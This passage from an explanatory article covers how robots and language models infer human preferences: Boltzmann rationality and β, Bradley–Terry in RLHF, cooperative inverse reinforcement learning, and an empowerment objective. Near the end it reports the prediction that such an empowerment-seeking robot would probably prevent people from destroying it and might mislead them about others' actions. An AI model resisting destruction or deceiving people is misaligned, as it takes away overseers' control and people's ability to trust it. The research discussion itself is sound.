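| Says they prefer fruit to cake | Said the opposite | An evening with fruit and an evening with cake |
| Moves the fruit to the front of a shelf the robot has just stocked | Moved something else | The possible arrangements of the shelf |
| Switches the robot off as it unpacks a cake | Let it carry on | Stopping there and finishing the job |
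| Says "Don't buy cake" | Given another instruction | The shopping trips that fit each instruction |
| Left the cake untouched before the robot arrived | Left the kitchen in another state | The past events that could have led to each state |

Considering what else the person could have said helps the robot interpret instructions sensibly. A robot could obey "Don't buy cake" by buying nothing, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. How the person responds to the robot's behaviour is also informative. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks it was about to do something seriously wrong.

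The formula makes evidence easy to combine, because the robot can multiply the probabilities of everything the person did. But each new kind of evidence requires a new guess about the options the person was choosing from, and Freedman and colleagues showed how badly a wrong guess can mislead a robot. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

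### How reliable each kind of evidence is

Suppose the robot is 97 per cent sure that a person prefers cake, after seeing them choose cake on seven evenings and fruit on three. It then asks them which they prefer, and they say "fruit". If the robot assumes that answers, like actions, are right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that the person prefers cake falls only to about 93 per cent. If it assumes that answers are right 99 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 23 per cent. With a gap in value of 0.85 between the foods, these assumptions correspond to β values of 1 and 5.4.

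In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues therefore estimated β separately for each kind of feedback. They first gave people a known goal, so that mistakes in pursuing it would show how reliable each kind of feedback was. They then used these estimates to infer unknown goals. In simulations where the person made many mistakes, this worked much better than setting β to 1.

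Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person choosing between two foods mistakenly takes the one worth 1 less to them. With a β of 1, the model gives this mistake a probability of 27 per cent. With a β of 10, the probability is about 0.005 per cent, so a single mistake would almost rule out the true reward function. Underestimating β makes the robot slower to reach a conclusion, which is usually safer.

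Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations when people act poorly, even when β is the same for both. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could do. A careless person choosing from a full fridge will often take something that reveals little about the two foods the robot is unsure of. A comparison limits the choice to those two. Demonstrations reveal more than comparisons when a person chooses well, because that person has passed over many more options. Jeon and colleagues had found it best to start with demonstrations and then move to comparisons, but that order can be wrong for someone who is bad at demonstrating.

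In a study of seven people, researchers used slippery controls in a simple navigation game to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations, and it helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Learning from comparisons improved little, because the participants already answered them almost perfectly. The study shows that the method can work, but it is too small, with one game and seven people, to show how often it would.

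The method was less successful with systematic biases. In the simulations, a fitted β helped with people who were short-sighted or who cared only about the best moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, and a robot that knew the actual bias often did far better. The calibration also assumes that people are as reliable in pursuing their own goals as they are with goals the researchers assign. Someone asked to fetch fruit for a guest would probably do so reliably. The robot would infer a high β and then use it to interpret the same person's choices when they were tempted by cake.

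### The same assumption in language models

To train a language model on human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward function to their judgements. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(r(y₁)) gives the Boltzmann formula for two options with a β of 1. The developers therefore assume that the people who judge the answers are nearly rational. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates the formula with the binary logit model, a standard economic model of choice.

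The model also assumes that one set of numbers can represent everybody's preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three consistent people together produce an inconsistent record. In a shared house, it might look like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cake | Fruit | Yoghurt |
| B | Fruit | Yoghurt | Cake |
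| C | Yoghurt | Cake | Fruit |

Of three people, two prefer cake to fruit, two prefer fruit to yoghurt, and two prefer yoghurt to cake. No reward function can represent these majority preferences, because they form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model fits them best by giving all three foods the same reward, which treats each choice as a coin toss even though nobody has made a mistake. One alternative is to learn the comparisons themselves and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here, that policy serves each food a third of the time.

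*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that one person's preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, when different qualities matter most in different comparisons. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), several popular alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model still cannot represent such cycles, though some recent ones can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal what kinds of people are in a mixed group, which would require each person to rank at least three answers.

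Pooling can affect the result even when there is no circle. Suppose three of five people rank cake first, fruit second and yoghurt third, and the other two rank fruit first, yoghurt second and cake third. Most prefer cake to either alternative, but if every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives fruit the highest reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the model's ranking matches the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking. It also cites a 2025 result that RLHF follows the majority if only one person judges each pair.

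A small departure from the model could also greatly increase the amount of data needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that the number of comparisons needed for n answers rises from roughly n log n to roughly n² as soon as the model is slightly wrong. For 1,000 answers, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 7,000 comparisons to a million. This is a worst-case result, in which the departures from the model are as unhelpful as possible.

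The newer models mostly address disagreement and inconsistency. They don't show whether a person's comparison serves that person's goals.

### When the person can teach

In the methods described so far, the robot interprets people who act for themselves or answer its questions. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the technical basis of Russell's assistance games, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more active arrangement, in which a person and a robot play a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they proved that a person who acts as though the robot weren't there can do worse than one who takes its learning into account.

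For example, suppose cake is worth 1 to the person and fruit is worth 1.5, but tonight the fruit is in the cellar and the effort of fetching it takes 0.8 off that value. If they ignore the robot, they will take the cake, because the fruit would be worth 0.7 after the trip. The robot initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that fruit is worth 0.5 to them, so it buys cake for the next ten evenings, and their total is 11. If fetching the fruit persuades the robot to buy fruit instead, they lose 0.3 tonight but their total is 15.7.

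A robot that expects this kind of teaching should interpret actions differently. It would infer that anyone who takes the cake prefers cake, because someone who liked fruit best would have gone to the cellar. The table compares this robot with one that uses the ordinary Boltzmann model with a β of 1. Both start with a 40 per cent probability that the person prefers fruit.

| What the robot expects | Probability of preferring fruit, if the person takes the cake | Probability of preferring fruit, if the person fetches the fruit |
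|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy choice | 33% | 57% |
| Perfect teaching | 0% | 100% |

If the person is teaching, both robots buy fruit after seeing the person go to the cellar. If a fruit-lover isn't teaching and takes the cake, the robot that expects teaching becomes certain of the wrong answer. The other robot changes its estimate only slightly and could still learn from what the person does the next evening.

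Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan found a similar difference with real people in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). In simulations, a robot that expected teaching did best with a person who taught as the model predicted. When real people taught, it did worse than a robot that took their demonstrations literally. Milli and Dragan suggest that people sometimes just do the task even when they are supposed to be teaching. In their theoretical ranking, the literal robot does worse than the other robot at its best but better than it at its worst, whether or not the person teaches. Designers who are unsure how people will behave therefore have a reason to prefer the literal robot.

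Cooperation lets people provide better evidence, but the robot needs a model of how they will do so. The original version of the game assumed that the person plays rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a faster way to solve the game that also works with other models of the person, but the designers still have to supply one.

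### Helping without knowing the goal

A robot might avoid the problem by not trying to infer the person's goal at all. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a robot that preserves people's power to achieve many possible goals. It neither knows nor estimates which of these goals a person actually has. For each goal g, it calculates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, reduced for any delay. It then measures the person's power in bits:

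power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who could reliably achieve either of two goals has a power of 1 bit, and someone who could achieve only one has 0. Squaring the probability of achieving each goal favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. A longer formula combines different people's power over time and gives extra weight to those with the least power.

Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, make commitments people can rely on, and avoid offering too many options. It would usually let people pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about what others will do if this helped them coordinate. These predictions come from simple mathematical examples and informal arguments, not tests with people.

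The robot needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. That model is the planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, so the proposal does without the reward function but still relies on a rationality assumption. The table applies the formula to one evening in the kitchen, when the person might want cake or fruit. If there is only one food in the house, their power is 0 bits.

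| The robot's model of the person | Chance of taking cake, if they want cake | Chance of taking fruit, if they want fruit | Power with both foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the food they want | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Takes it 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0.70 bits |
| Takes it 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | −0.03 bits |
| Finds cake hard to resist | 95% | 30% | −0.01 bits |

In the first two rows, the robot would keep both foods. In the last two, it would slightly favour leaving only one, because the person would choose the wrong food so often. It would have no reason to remove one rather than the other, since it does not know what the person wants. The differences in the last two rows are tiny, and considering future evenings or other goals could change the result. But if the person took fruit on three evenings for good reasons that the robot could not see, the first row would be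 correct, and removing either food would reduce their power by a full bit.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that an inaccurate model of human behaviour could lead the robot to wrongly conclude that it was empowering people. They suggest that the robot should not pursue its measure of power too single-mindedly. They also describe a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are more likely and gives them more weight, but this would again require it to infer goals from behaviour.
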